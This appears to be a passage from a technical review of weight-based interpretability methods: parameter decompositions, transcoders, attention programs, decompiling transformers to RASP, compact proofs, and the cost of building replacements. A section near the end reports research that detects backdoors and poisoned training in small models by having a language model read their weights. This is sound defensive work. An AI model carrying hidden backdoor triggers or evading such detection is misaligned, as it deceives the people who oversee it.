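The loss of 2.72 shows that the parts add up to the weights almost exactly, but it doesn't show whether they explain the model. An explanation has to leave out most of the parts, which raises the loss by 0.2 to 0.3.

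The decomposition also falls well short of its own standard of mechanistic faithfulness. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after the search for damaging multipliers ran for 20 steps, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 40 after 320 steps, although the search could change only parts that the selector had rated as less than fully important. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would be too strict a requirement, since an adversary can add up small, random interference from many inactive parts, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

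### VPD against transcoders

In the same model, the researchers replaced all four MLP layers at once, using VPD, per-layer transcoders or cross-layer transcoders. Active units are not directly comparable across these methods, because a VPD part belongs to one of an MLP's two matrices, while a cross-layer feature writes to several layers. The researchers therefore measured sparsity in three ways: active units per matrix or transcoder, active units needed to reconstruct one MLP's output, and total active parameters. By all three measures, VPD raised the loss less than the transcoders did at the same sparsity.

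VPD had two advantages in this comparison. It trained on 13 billion tokens (400,000 steps of 64 texts with 512 tokens each), while the transcoders trained on 500 million. It also trained on the model's final output, while the transcoders trained on the output of each MLP. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained and tested the methods on the same range of objectives, VPD no longer did better on every test. The transcoders did worse when the test differed from their training objective, and this affected VPD less.

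The researchers used intruder detection to compare interpretability. A language model is given several texts that activate a unit and one that does not, and has to pick out the odd one. VPD parts scored about as well as ordinary transcoder features, but only after the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. Transcoders trained on the final output scored lower than VPD, so the objective that makes a replacement more accurate may also make its features less readable.

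VPD was less prone than transcoders to feature splitting, the tendency of larger trained networks to divide one general feature into many narrow ones. When the researchers varied the number of parts available to VPD from half to four times the usual number, only 6,500 to 7,000 were ever active. The number of active transcoder features grew roughly in line with the number available. VPD's stable count suggests that its number of active parts reflects something about the model rather than the researchers' settings.

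Bushnaq and colleagues at Goodfire also edited the model by hand. They found a part that is active on the eyes of emoticons such as ":)" and changed its write vector to promote the letter "o", so that the model produced surprised faces. They present this as a precise change that required no further training. LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method, had a stronger effect than the hand edit for the same amount of change elsewhere when it was trained on 947 examples. With only ten examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the hand edit near the emoticons but more in other text. The researchers chose this task because few parts seemed to be involved, so it is a favourable case for hand editing.

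### Why VPD did worse on single matrices

VPD was the least accurate method in Yan and colleagues' comparison. On the GPT-2 output matrix, its loss was still too far from the original model's after 1.6 billion tokens for them to compare circuits. They had to change its objective so that it reconstructed the matrix's own output instead of the model's final predictions. This version matched the loss of SWD and the transcoders after 4.2 million tokens, but its circuits had more edges than SWD's.

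The two sets of results are compatible because the experiments measured different things. Yan and colleagues compared replacements with CE deltas of about 0.001. In the experiment by Bushnaq and colleagues, keeping only the important parts of all 24 matrices raised the loss by more than 0.2, which they accepted in order to use few parts per token. SWD can use all of its units on every token. Comparing the methods at a near-zero increase in loss therefore favours SWD, but fixing the number of active parts would favour VPD.

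VPD's read and write vectors are also dense, like those of an SVD, so it can't do well in a count of edges. The original VPD run used about eight times as many training tokens as the modified version on GPT-2, whose selector was a small MLP with 128 hidden units instead of a large transformer. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that VPD usually requires careful tuning for each new model.

### Tying parts to activation features

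Independent tests on larger models have been less favourable to VPD. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that weights alone don't determine which decomposition is the right one, and that activations can supply the missing information. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), trains a set of activation features and a set of rank-one parts together and pairs them up. Part $c$ is switched on exactly when feature $c$ is active:

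$$hW \approx \sum_c g_c\,(h \cdot r_c)\,w_c^\top, \qquad g_c = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if feature } c \text{ is active} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The features must reconstruct the residual stream, as in an SAE, and the parts must reconstruct the matrix's output. The shared switch gives each part a readable label for when it is in use, so ASPD needs no separate selector.

A transcoder is a special case of this scheme. An active ReLU feature with encoder vector $e$, bias $b$ and decoder vector $d$ contributes $(h \cdot e + b)\,d^\top$. Apart from the bias, this is a rank-one matrix applied to the input. The vector $e$ determines both when the part is on and how strongly it acts, whereas ASPD uses separate directions for the two. Cao and colleagues conclude that a transcoder is a kind of parameter decomposition. They tried adding VPD's requirement that the parts sum to the original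 weights, but left it out of ASPD because the results were mixed or worse. ASPD's parts are therefore a trained approximation of what a matrix does on real text, and in parameter faithfulness they are closer to a transcoder than to SWD or VPD.

The researchers trained ASPD, a transcoder and VPD on one matrix in each of three models, using 2 billion tokens and an average of 32 active parts. They measured interpretability with intruder detection, where guessing scores 0.20. To test editing, they chose a feature of an independently trained SAE, removed from the weights the parts that affected it most, and measured how much that feature changed relative to the others. The editing score is this relative change divided by the relative change from removing random parts, so a score of 1 is no better than chance.

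| Method | GPT-2 Small: intruder / editing | Gemma 2 2B: intruder / editing | Qwen3 8B: intruder / editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 / 3.1 | 0.62 / 2.7 | 0.57 / 6.7 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 / 3.0 | 0.29 / 4.3 | 0.60 / 2.5 |
| VPD | 0.37 / 0.9 | 0.20 / 0.5 | 0.22 / 0.9 |

On the two larger models, VPD's parts scored about at chance for interpretability. Ignoring low importances, which had helped in the 67-million-parameter model, made little difference. Adding ASPD's local reconstruction objective to VPD raised the intruder scores only slightly, to 0.25 on Gemma and 0.24 on Qwen. VPD's good results on a small model may not carry over to larger ones, or the method may need more tuning and a larger selector than it had here. The tests also used only one matrix from each model, although VPD was designed to decompose a whole network at once.

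The transcoder matched or beat ASPD on some tests, such as interpretability on Qwen and editing on Gemma. Tying parts to features clearly helped compared with VPD, but it is less clear that ASPD improves on transcoders, a method from 2024.

Cao and colleagues also trained ASPD on all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small, with 442,368 parts in total. To trace how one part affects another, they take the dot product of the first part's write vector and the second part's read vector, then multiply it by the first part's average contribution on tokens where the second is in use. This closely resembles the connection between two transcoder features, except that the first part's contribution is averaged over a sample of text. In one example, a part in an MLP's first matrix that responds to the names of news organisations such as NBC and Fox connects strongly to a part in the same MLP's second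 matrix that is active in news contexts generally.

They also looked for the known IOI circuit, in which some attention heads detect that a name has occurred twice and a later head uses this to stop the model from repeating that name. ASPD found parts in the early heads that respond to repeated names and feed into parts of the later head. Removing one pair of parts from the later head's weights largely suppressed the attention pattern that this step depends on. Because this edit changed the original weights, it is evidence about GPT-2 itself and not only about the replacement. But the researchers knew from earlier work which heads to examine and what to expect in them. Some parts were also broader than the mechanism. The circuit needs a signal for the word after "John", but ASPD found a part for the word after any name.

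## Can attention heads or whole networks be rewritten as programs?

A program such as "attend to the previous token and copy it" could describe in plain terms what an attention head does. SWD and ASPD split the head's matrices into factors, which don't provide such a description. A program could also explain the head's attention patterns, which attribution graphs freeze and so can't explain. Researchers have read such programs from weights and have also fitted them to recorded attention patterns. They have rewritten some small networks, each trained on a single task, entirely as programs.

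### What a head's weights determine

An attention head has four weight matrices, for queries, keys, values and outputs. The query and key matrices always act together, and so do the value and output matrices. If $x_i$ is the residual-stream vector of token $i$, the score that token $i$ gives to token $j$ before the softmax is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$$

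and the head's output at token $i$ is

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

The query-key matrix $W_{QK}$ determines which tokens an attention head attends to, and the output-value matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what it copies from them. Computing either matrix requires only the weights.

In the first layer, $x_j$ is the token's embedding plus a vector for its position. Let $E$ hold the embeddings of the whole vocabulary as columns, and let $U$ be the matrix that turns a residual-stream vector into a score for each possible output token. If we ignore position, $E^\top W_{QK} E$ is a table of attention scores between every pair of tokens. The table $U W_{OV} E$ shows how much attending to each token raises or lowers the score of each output token.

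In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) read these tables in networks with one attention head and no MLP. They trained 151 such networks to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The largest component in a singular value decomposition of the query-key table was about 620 times as large as the next. This component was nearly constant across query tokens and rose steadily with the key token, so every token attends most to the largest number. Raising a number by 1 increased its score by 1.24 on average, which multiplies its share of attention by about 3.4. In the output-value table, the diagonal entry was the largest in its row for all numbers above about 7, so the head copies the number it attends to. The weights therefore support a short program that attends to the largest number and outputs it.

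Later layers are harder to read because $x_j$ then also contains the outputs of earlier heads and MLPs. Normalisation is another difficulty because it divides each vector by a number that depends on the input. Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, dealt with both problems in small attention-only models that fill in masked tokens. They studied induction heads, which find where the current context appears earlier or later in the text and copy the missing token from there. They replaced the varying divisor with a constant calibrated on training data, merged it into the weights, and fine-tuned the model briefly. In the two-layer models, perplexity hardly changed (from 117.5 to 117.2), but a measure of induction fell from 4.13 to 3.67.

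If normalisation is set aside, an induction head's score is a sum of terms, one for each pair of earlier components that contribute to the query and the key. In representative heads, the largest term had the same first-layer head as the source of both the query and the key. That first-layer head records which token is next to the current one, so the induction head finds a matching place by comparing neighbouring tokens. But Catruna and Radoi used the weights to explain induction heads that they had already found by running the models on data and switching heads off.

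### How text length affects a rule

The weights determine the scores, but a token's share of attention also depends on how many other tokens compete with it. Suppose a head gives the previous token a score of 8 and every other token a score of 0. Among $n$ positions, the previous token receives

$$\frac{e^8}{e^8 + n - 1}$$

of the attention. Since $e^8$ is about 2,981, this is 97 percent among 100 positions but only 23 percent among 10,000. "Attend to the previous token" is thus a good description of this head on a short text and a poor one on a long text, although the weights are the same. To keep 97 percent among 10,000 positions, the head would need a score of about 12.6. A program for an attention head should therefore either give the range of lengths for which it holds or include the softmax.

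The same problem could affect the networks that find the largest number. With the average step of 1.24, a single 40 receives 53 percent of the attention when the other three numbers are all 39, but it would receive only 46 percent if there were four 39s. The rule works for the four-number task but might fail if the same weights had to process a longer list.

### Programs fitted to attention patterns

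Hayes and colleagues, who fitted their programs to recorded attention patterns rather than reading them from the weights, covered all 1,664 heads of BERT-base, GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama 3.2 3B. The recordings came from short children's stories. The language model that wrote the programs (mainly Claude Sonnet 4) revised each one once, after seeing where it had done best and worst. The researchers scored the programs by intersection over union (IoU), which compares the real attention matrix $A$ with the predicted matrix $\hat{A}$:

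$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}$$

If a token gives 0.9 of its attention to the previous token and 0.1 to the first, and the program predicts 1 for the previous token, the IoU for that token is $0.9/1.1$, or 0.82.

For 96 percent of GPT-2's heads, a program written for some other head scored higher than the head's own program. Choosing the best program from the whole library raised the average IoU from 0.46 to 0.61 in GPT-2 and from 0.28 to 0.67 in TinyLlama. (Elsewhere, the paper gives 0.69 and 0.74 for the best programs.) The programs the language model wrote therefore seldom captured what was distinctive about a particular head. The method works more like matching heads to a library of common patterns, and many GPT-2 heads matched programs that attend mainly to the first token.

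Hayes and colleagues then put the programs into the models, starting with the heads that the programs fitted best. Each program replaced only the head's attention matrix, not its value and output matrices, so it determined where the head attended but not what it copied. With 25 percent of heads replaced, perplexity rose by as little as 16 percent on average across the three models other than BERT. They measured this on the dataset of stories they had used to write the programs.

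Two controls help interpret this result. In the first, heads were given programs from the wrong category, such as a syntactic program for a head that attends to the first token. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000 percent once 5 to 10 percent of heads had been replaced. This control is weak because a wrong program makes the head copy from the wrong tokens, which can do more damage than copying nothing. In the second, more informative control, the heads' output was set to zero. In GPT-2 and Llama, this was worse than using programs at every share of heads tested. In TinyLlama, however, programs did no better than zeroing until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or zeroed.

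Hayes and colleagues suggest that most of the first heads they replaced were attention sinks, which focus on a token such as the first and contribute little. This also limits what their question-answering results can show. They could replace 30 to 40 percent of heads without a significant loss of accuracy, but removing heads worked almost as well until about a third were gone in TinyLlama and half in GPT-2.

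These programs imitate behaviour on one kind of text, and the researchers did not check them against the heads' query-key matrices. A program could match a head's patterns on children's stories and still fail on computer code, even if the head follows the same rule on both.

### Heads with a fixed pattern

The simplest possible attention program ignores the words and uses the same pattern for every text. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, tested such patterns as a way to make training cheaper. They trained a language model halfway, ran it on a calibration sample (32 texts in the main experiments), and averaged each head's attention matrix over the sample. They selected the heads whose patterns varied least and approximated each average with a formula:

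$$P_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\alpha_j + \rho_{i-j})}{\sum_{k \le i}\exp(\alpha_k + \rho_{i-k})}$$

$\alpha_j$ measures how strongly the head tends to attend to position $j$, and $\rho_{i-j}$ measures how strongly it tends to attend to a token at distance $i-j$, so each pattern is easy to read. The selected heads kept their value and output matrices, and the whole model then resumed training with the patterns fixed.

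Replacing a quarter of the heads with fixed patterns during training raised the final perplexity by 0.77 percent in a model with 124 million parameters and by 0.51 percent in one with 1 billion. In the smaller model, making the same replacement after training raised perplexity by 8.17 percent. The increase is small in the first case mainly because the rest of the network adapts during the remaining training. With that adaptation, the choice of pattern made little difference when Li and colleagues replaced up to a quarter of the heads, even though one of the five kinds they compared was random. The final perplexity therefore doesn't measure how well a pattern describes what the head originally did.

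Their test on Qwen3-4B, a finished model that they did not retrain, is more relevant to interpretability. Replacing 10 percent of its heads lowered accuracy on five tasks by an average of 0.37 percentage points, and replacing more heads caused larger losses. This suggests that about a tenth of the heads in that model need little information about the words for these tasks. However, in the 124-million-parameter model, the selected heads spread their attention widely, unlike precise heads such as previous-token heads. They placed 19 percent of their attention on the most recent 64 tokens, compared with 41 percent for the other heads in the same layers.

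### Translating a whole transformer

RASP is a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Its `select` operation scores pairs of tokens, `aggregate` collects information from the selected tokens, and element-wise operations act on each token separately, like an MLP. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dialect called D-RASP and a method for translating trained transformers into it.

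Huang and colleagues begin by translating the weights exactly, which requires no text. In the first layer, each residual-stream vector is the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding. A head's score therefore splits into four tables, for token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each table becomes a line of the program. Its rows and columns stand for particular tokens or positions, so a person can read them, unlike the entries of the residual stream. They prove that repeating this through all the layers reproduces the transformer exactly if every normalisation step is linear.

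The resulting program is far too long to read, because it has separate lines for every route information can take through the heads. A one-layer network with four heads per layer needs 56 lines, and a four-layer network needs 16,201,616. The researchers simplify the program using gradient descent on inputs from the task. They train switches that remove lines while keeping the outputs close to the original's. They also fit a constant for each normalisation step and try to replace each MLP with several smaller ones that each take a single variable. Finally, where possible, they replace tables and functions with standard ones, such as "same token" or "previous position". The program therefore starts from the weights, but its final form depends on data and contains newly fitted parts.

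Both of these networks reduced to equivalent three-line programs on the task of finding the most frequent character in a string. Each program calculates each character's share of the string, uses the shares as scores, and turns the scores into probabilities. For "abbab", the shares are 0.4 for "a" and 0.6 for "b", so the output is "b".

Huang and colleagues count a program as successful if its match accuracy is at least 90 percent. Match accuracy is the share of inputs on which the program's predictions match the network's at every position that counts towards the answer. The test inputs are up to 150 tokens long, although the networks were trained on inputs of at most about 50. The table separates tasks by whether the best network they trained also worked on inputs longer than those in training. A formal language here is a set of strings that follow an exact rule, such as having balanced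 brackets.

| Kind of task | Network works on longer inputs: tasks / successful programs | Network fails on longer inputs: tasks / successful programs |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting and copying | 8 / 8 | 3 / 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 / 9 | 3 / 0 |

Several programs match known ideas about transformers. A network that copies strings in which no character repeats uses an induction head. A network that sorts numbers attends most to the next larger number after the current one in sorted order. For brackets nested up to four deep, the program compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets and allows another opening bracket only if fewer than four are still open.

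A failed decompilation doesn't show that the network has no simple algorithm. Huang and colleagues argue that a network that fails on longer inputs probably relies on shortcuts for which no short program exists. If the program only has to match the network on lengths from training, they can decompile only some of these networks. But the method also failed on five formal languages where the network did work on longer inputs. For brackets nested up to three deep, it failed because it could not make the normalisation linear, although it succeeded for depths of two, four and twelve.

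### Replacing an MLP with an integral

A decompiled program can still contain an MLP that people understand only from its inputs and outputs. Researchers have explained how the neurons produce the result in one well-studied case, modular addition. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies transformers that add two numbers modulo 59, where the count returns to 0 after 58. These transformers attend equally to both numbers, so their only nonlinear step is a ReLU MLP with 512 neurons.

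The network represents a number $a$ as a point on a circle, $(\cos ka, \sin ka)$, for a few values of $k$ that are multiples of $2\pi/59$. Attention averages the points for $a$ and $b$:

$$\cos\!\big(\tfrac{k}{2}(a-b)\big)\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b),\; \sin\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)\Big)$$

The average contains half the angle that the network needs for the sum, so the MLP has to double it. Researchers had previously run the MLP on every possible input and confirmed that it does this, but they hadn't explained how.

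Yip and colleagues found the answer in the phases of the neurons' weights. A neuron that reads the input with a phase shift $\phi_i$ writes to the output with a shift of almost exactly $2\phi_i$. Apart from a common factor, the neurons for one value of $k$ give answer $c$ the score

$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big[\cos(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b) + \phi_i)\big]\cos(kc + 2\phi_i)$$

The phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so each neuron acts like one thin rectangle under a curve. The sum is therefore close to an integral with a known value:

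$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\big[\cos(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b) + \phi)\big]\cos(kc + 2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

The cosine is largest when $c$ equals $a+b$ modulo 59, the correct answer. The common factor, $|\cos(\tfrac{k}{2}(a-b))|$, makes the signal weak for some pairs $(a, b)$. The network partly compensates by also using frequencies of $2k$.

The formula's error depends on how far apart the neurons' phases are. If $h(\phi)$ is the function inside the integral, the error is at most

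$$\max|h'|\,\sum_i \int_{\text{rectangle } i} |\phi - \phi_i|\,d\phi$$

and the slope $|h'|$ never exceeds 2. For one value of $k$, the average gap between phases was 0.054, which corresponds to about 116 neurons around the circle. If they were evenly spaced, the bound would be about 0.17. The integral's average size is about 0.42, so the formula would be off by at most 40 percent on average. Yip and colleagues calculate their bounds from the network's actual weights, treating the linear part of ReLU separately. The calculation takes time roughly proportional to the number of neurons plus 59, without running the MLP on all 3,481 pairs of numbers. They call a bound non-vacuous if the relative error is below 100 percent, which is a low standard for accuracy, but the bound covers every input.

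Yip and colleagues report that the same explanation holds for another 150 transformers trained on this task. Like the polynomials that Belrose and Rigg compute, the integral replaces a long sum over neurons with a short formula. But the formula relies on a regular pattern in the weights, which MLPs in language models may not have.

### Proving how much a program explains

Gross and colleagues call this kind of guarantee a compact proof. They used the explanation of the head to prove a minimum accuracy for their largest-number networks over all 16.8 million possible inputs. The proof assumes that any part of the network the explanation leaves out takes the values that would lower accuracy the most. A better explanation leaves out less, so it should give a higher guaranteed accuracy for the same amount of computation. The table shows averages for the 151 networks, whose true accuracy is 99.9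 percent.

| Type of proof | Operations required | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check the query-key and output-value paths separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation to avoid checking every combination | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the query-key table and the direct path from input to output | 2 million | 61.0% |

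"Attend to the largest number and output it" describes these networks almost perfectly, but the shortest proofs guarantee much lower accuracy than the networks achieve. The gap comes from many small terms in the weights that have no apparent structure. Suppose there are 32 such terms, and each can change a score by 0.1 in either direction. If their signs were random, together they would typically change the score by about 0.6. Without knowing how they combine, a proof has to allow for a total change of 3.2. Gross and colleagues identify this build-up of unexplained error as a key obstacle to proofs of this kind.

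*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a test for any causal explanation, regardless of how it was found. In principle, researchers could therefore apply the same test to an explanation built from transcoder features and to one read from the weights.

### Networks written by a language model

Some neural networks are easy to turn back into code because they began as programs. In 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, could write the weights of a small network that plays a simple version of the video game Breakout, in a single reply and without training the network or running any code. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment at the Alan Turing Institute and then tried to recover the program from the weights.

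The researchers gave one of Astra's Breakout networks to Astra and to Claude Opus 5.5, which worked independently. They let both models analyse the weights with Python but told them not to run the network or simulate the game. Each model produced a Python program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Both found that two units track the ball's direction, four predict the column where it will land, and the second layer moves the paddle there. The models also decompiled weaker networks, including one that scored only 1 point, and reproduced those networks' mistakes.

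These networks look very different from trained ones. In the Breakout network from the original MIT experiment, only 815 of the 20,486 weights are nonzero, and some are as large as 1,000, so its units behave like on/off switches. A network of the same design trained by reinforcement learning uses nearly all its weights, and none is larger than 9.

When Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games of their own, Astra could read much less from the weights. It recovered the layout of the board, which a simple heatmap of the first layer also shows, but mostly missed how the game worked. It correctly identified a version of Whac-A-Mole but inferred that the player collects a mole by stepping on it, when the player has to choose the "do nothing" action. The comparison with the written networks isn't entirely fair, because Astra had no tools in this test and wasn't given the rules. The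 study was also a three-day project with few runs per test.

Writing weights also works poorly for tasks that are hard to express as rules. Astra's networks classified 50 percent of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 97 percent for a trained network of the same size. However, Belrose and Rigg's quadratics came close to matching a trained digit classifier, so a formula may be a readable replacement where a short program is not.

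### Training a language model to read weights

Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion parameters to read the weights of tiny transformers with about 2,000 parameters. In the first experiment, the language model had to predict a transformer's output from its weights and an input. When it calculated a whole MLP at once, its accuracy stopped improving at 45 percent. It had learned to ignore the MLP's weights, since the MLP's input alone was enough to reach that score.

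Accuracy on new transformers rose to 99 percent after Kabra and colleagues split up the calculation, so that the language model carried out five matrix multiplications one at a time and ordinary code did the rest. This shows that a language model can extract exact information from weights. But the method does not explain the transformer, because it only repeats the transformer's own calculation and gives no shorter description of it.

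In the second experiment, the language model answered questions about a network's weights, such as whether the network had inactive neurons. The researchers trained it only on harmless faults, then used its answers to look for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. The probability that a network with a backdoor got a higher suspicion score than a clean one was 0.93 for backdoors that rely on attention and 0.81 for a mixture of types, where guessing would give 0.5. At a setting that caught 94 percent of the attention-based backdoors, the method also flagged 20 percent of clean networks. When training started from the model that had learned to simulate transformers, this probability fell to 0.73 on the mixture, which suggests that simulating a network and diagnosing its faults are largely different skills.

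Goworek and colleagues found a similar limit in language models with 190 million parameters. When Astra compared the weights of a clean model with those of one poisoned throughout training, it picked out the poisoned model in all ten attempts, but it never found the trigger phrase or described what the trigger did.

### What prevents this in large models

One obstacle is the number of routes through a network. Huang and colleagues' formula gives about $10^{26}$ lines for an exact translation of GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. Their method avoids writing out the full program by removing groups of lines in stages, but they have used it only on networks with up to four layers. For Weight Oracles, the obstacle is the number of weights, and Kabra and colleagues expect that feeding full weight matrices to a language model would become impractical beyond a few million parameters.

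Differences in architecture are probably a smaller problem. Huang and colleagues' translation relies on one fixed vector per position, as in GPT-2. Most current models instead rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on position, so the query-key table changes with distance. The translation also requires linear normalisation, but earlier work found that researchers can fine-tune language models to work without the nonlinear part of normalisation, with little loss in performance.

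A program for a language model is also much harder to check. The modular addition task has only 3,481 possible inputs, each with a known correct answer. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 2.5 billion texts of just two tokens. Compact proofs were meant to avoid checking every input, but their worst-case errors already grow quickly in a network with a single attention head.

Most importantly, a short program for the whole model may not exist. Huang and colleagues think a language model is unlikely to have one, because its training data contains so much varied grammar and knowledge. They think it might still contain short programs for particular tasks. Induction heads support this idea, since they occur in real language models and correspond to one of the decompiled programs. However, Huang and colleagues have not yet tested their method on a language model.

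## What does each approach cost?

Weight-derived replacements are attractive in practice because they should take few resources to build. A full comparison also has to count storage, the labelling of the replacement's parts, and rebuilding when the model changes, along with the data and computation used to build it. A formula computed from the weights saves the most on data and computation, but it can take more storage and more work to label than a trained network.

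### Training data and computation

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) presented SAEs for every layer of Google's open models Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The main release contains more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total. Training each SAE took 4 to 16 billion tokens, and the whole project used more than 20 percent of the computation used to train GPT-3.

Training a single SAE takes much less compute. A training step on 4,096 tokens took 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips for an SAE with 131,072 features. At that speed, training on 8 billion tokens takes about a day if the activations are already on disk. The whole project needed far more compute because it covered three places in every layer, with several SAEs of different sparsity at each.

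CLTs are larger, and all their layers have to train together. The table gives the published figures, along with those for ASPD, a trained decomposition of the weights. An H100-hour is one hour on one Nvidia H100, a common data-centre GPU.

| Trained replacement | Features or parts | Training tokens | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draye and colleagues: CLT for Llama 3.2 1B | 1 million | 0.3 billion | 136 H100-hours |
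| Ameisen and colleagues: CLT for Gemma 2 2B (estimate) | 2 million | 1 billion | 210 H100-hours |
| Ameisen and colleagues: CLT for Gemma 2 9B (estimate) | 5 million | 3 billion | 3,844 H100-hours |
| Ameisen and colleagues: CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | about 16 billion | not published |
| Cao and colleagues: ASPD for GPT-2 Small | 0.44 million | 2 billion | 250,000 steps on 4 GPUs |

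If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, the two estimates for Gemma 2 come to about $630 and $11,500. Many university groups could afford either amount, though each covers a single successful run and excludes any failed ones.

Working on weights can still require a lot of storage, as the ASPD row shows. ASPD's read and write vectors for GPT-2 Small contain about 1 billion numbers, eight times as many as the model itself. SWD, which solves for sparse factors directly, needed only thousands of calibration tokens per matrix.

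### The size of a cross-layer transcoder

Suppose a model has $L$ layers and a residual stream of width $d$, and its CLT has $F$ features per layer. Besides its encoder vector, a feature in the first layer has $L$ decoder vectors, a feature in the second has $L-1$, and so on down to one in the last layer. Leaving out biases and thresholds, the number of parameters is

$$P = F\,d\left(L + \frac{L(L+1)}{2}\right)$$

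For GPT-2 Small with 24,576 features per layer, this gives

$$24{,}576 \times 768 \times (12 + 78) \approx 1.7 \text{ billion}$$

GPT-2 Small has 124 million parameters, so the CLT is almost 14 times as large as the model it explains. Twelve per-layer transcoders with the same number of features would have 453 million parameters. But Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs did as well as per-layer transcoders or better with the same training compute, because CLTs needed far fewer features to reach a given level of performance.

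A CLT's decoders grow with the square of the number of layers, which is a problem for deep models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) includes SAEs and skip transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but CLTs only for the two smallest, with 270 million and 1 billion. Its CLT code skips inactive features, which keeps the computation roughly proportional to the number of layers. Each CLT was also initialized from single-layer transcoders that had already been trained, which shortened the run.

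Training a network takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Ameisen and colleagues estimate $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ operations for the Gemma 2 2B CLT, which implies about 63 billion parameters. When Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues replicated the CLT work, they could store each parameter in 2 bytes, but the standard optimiser also keeps two running averages per parameter, normally at 4 bytes each. At a total of 10 bytes per parameter, the Gemma CLT needs 630 gigabytes of memory, almost all that eight H100s have.

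The estimates for Gemma 2 also assume that the GPUs run at half their peak speed. On the same assumption, the Llama CLT, which has about 20 billion parameters, should have taken around 20 H100-hours to train, but it took 136. A group without highly tuned code will probably need several times the estimated GPU time.

### Storing activations

Trained replacements need activations from the original model, which take up far more space than the replacement itself. For 8 billion tokens, the activations from one place in one layer of Gemma 2 9B fill about 100 tebibytes (110 terabytes). Lieberum and colleagues stored about 20 pebibytes (23 petabytes) in total. They calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is usually at least ten times cheaper than running the model again to regenerate them. Google DeepMind's announcement of the successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), gives a figure of about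 110 petabytes, roughly five times as much.

One reason to store activations is to shuffle them, so that each training batch mixes tokens from many texts. Ameisen and colleagues found that training without shuffling gave significantly worse results. Lindsey and colleagues found that it made training less stable but barely affected the final result, and they suggest that large batches make shuffling less important. If they are right, a small group can compute activations during training and store very little.

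Compressing the activations also saves storage. Draye and colleagues cut those for their Llama CLT from about 20 terabytes to about 4 by rounding each number to 8 bits and compressing the files. They report a 12.5 percent reconstruction error from the rounding, which is large enough to matter for a method that aims to reconstruct MLP outputs accurately.

### Spreading the cost

Only the builder has to collect activations and train the replacement, and afterwards anyone can download it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, for example, used Qwen-3 transcoders that another group had trained. Both Gemma Scope releases have a licence that permits reuse. The CLT for GPT-2 Small would be a 3.4-gigabyte file at 2 bytes per parameter.

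The software for analysis is public as well. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that computes attribution graphs for open models, with a web interface on Neuronpedia. Users had made over 7,000 graphs there by the time Lindsey and colleagues wrote their review. Spread over that many graphs, the GPU time used for training is small. It would be less than two minutes per graph if they had all come from a single CLT that took 210 H100-hours to train, though the true figure is higher because the graphs cover several models.

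Sharing trained replacements works only for models that many people study. Someone with a proprietary model, or a private fine-tuned version of an open one, has to train a replacement or hope that a public one still fits.

### The size of a quadratic formula

A formula in closed form needs almost no data beyond the mean and covariance of the inputs, and computing it takes seconds. The trouble is its length. An MLP in GPT-2 Small has 768 inputs, which form $768 \times 769 / 2 = 295{,}296$ different products of two inputs (counting squares). Each of the 768 outputs needs a coefficient for every product, plus 768 linear coefficients and a constant:

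$$768 \times (295{,}296 + 768 + 1) \approx 227 \text{ million}$$

The MLP has 4.7 million weights, and the quadratic has 48 times as many coefficients. Replacing all 12 MLPs would take 2.7 billion coefficients, which is more parameters than the CLT has.

The quadratic grows with the cube of the model's width and the MLP only with its square, so the gap is larger in wider models. At a width of 4,096, which is typical of models with about 7 billion parameters, one quadratic has about 34 billion coefficients. At 2 bytes each, that is 69 gigabytes for a single MLP and 2.2 terabytes for a model with 32 layers. Belrose and Rigg's general procedure also builds a larger intermediate array, with an entry for every combination of a neuron and an ordered pair of inputs. For GPT-2 Small, this array has 1.8 billion entries.

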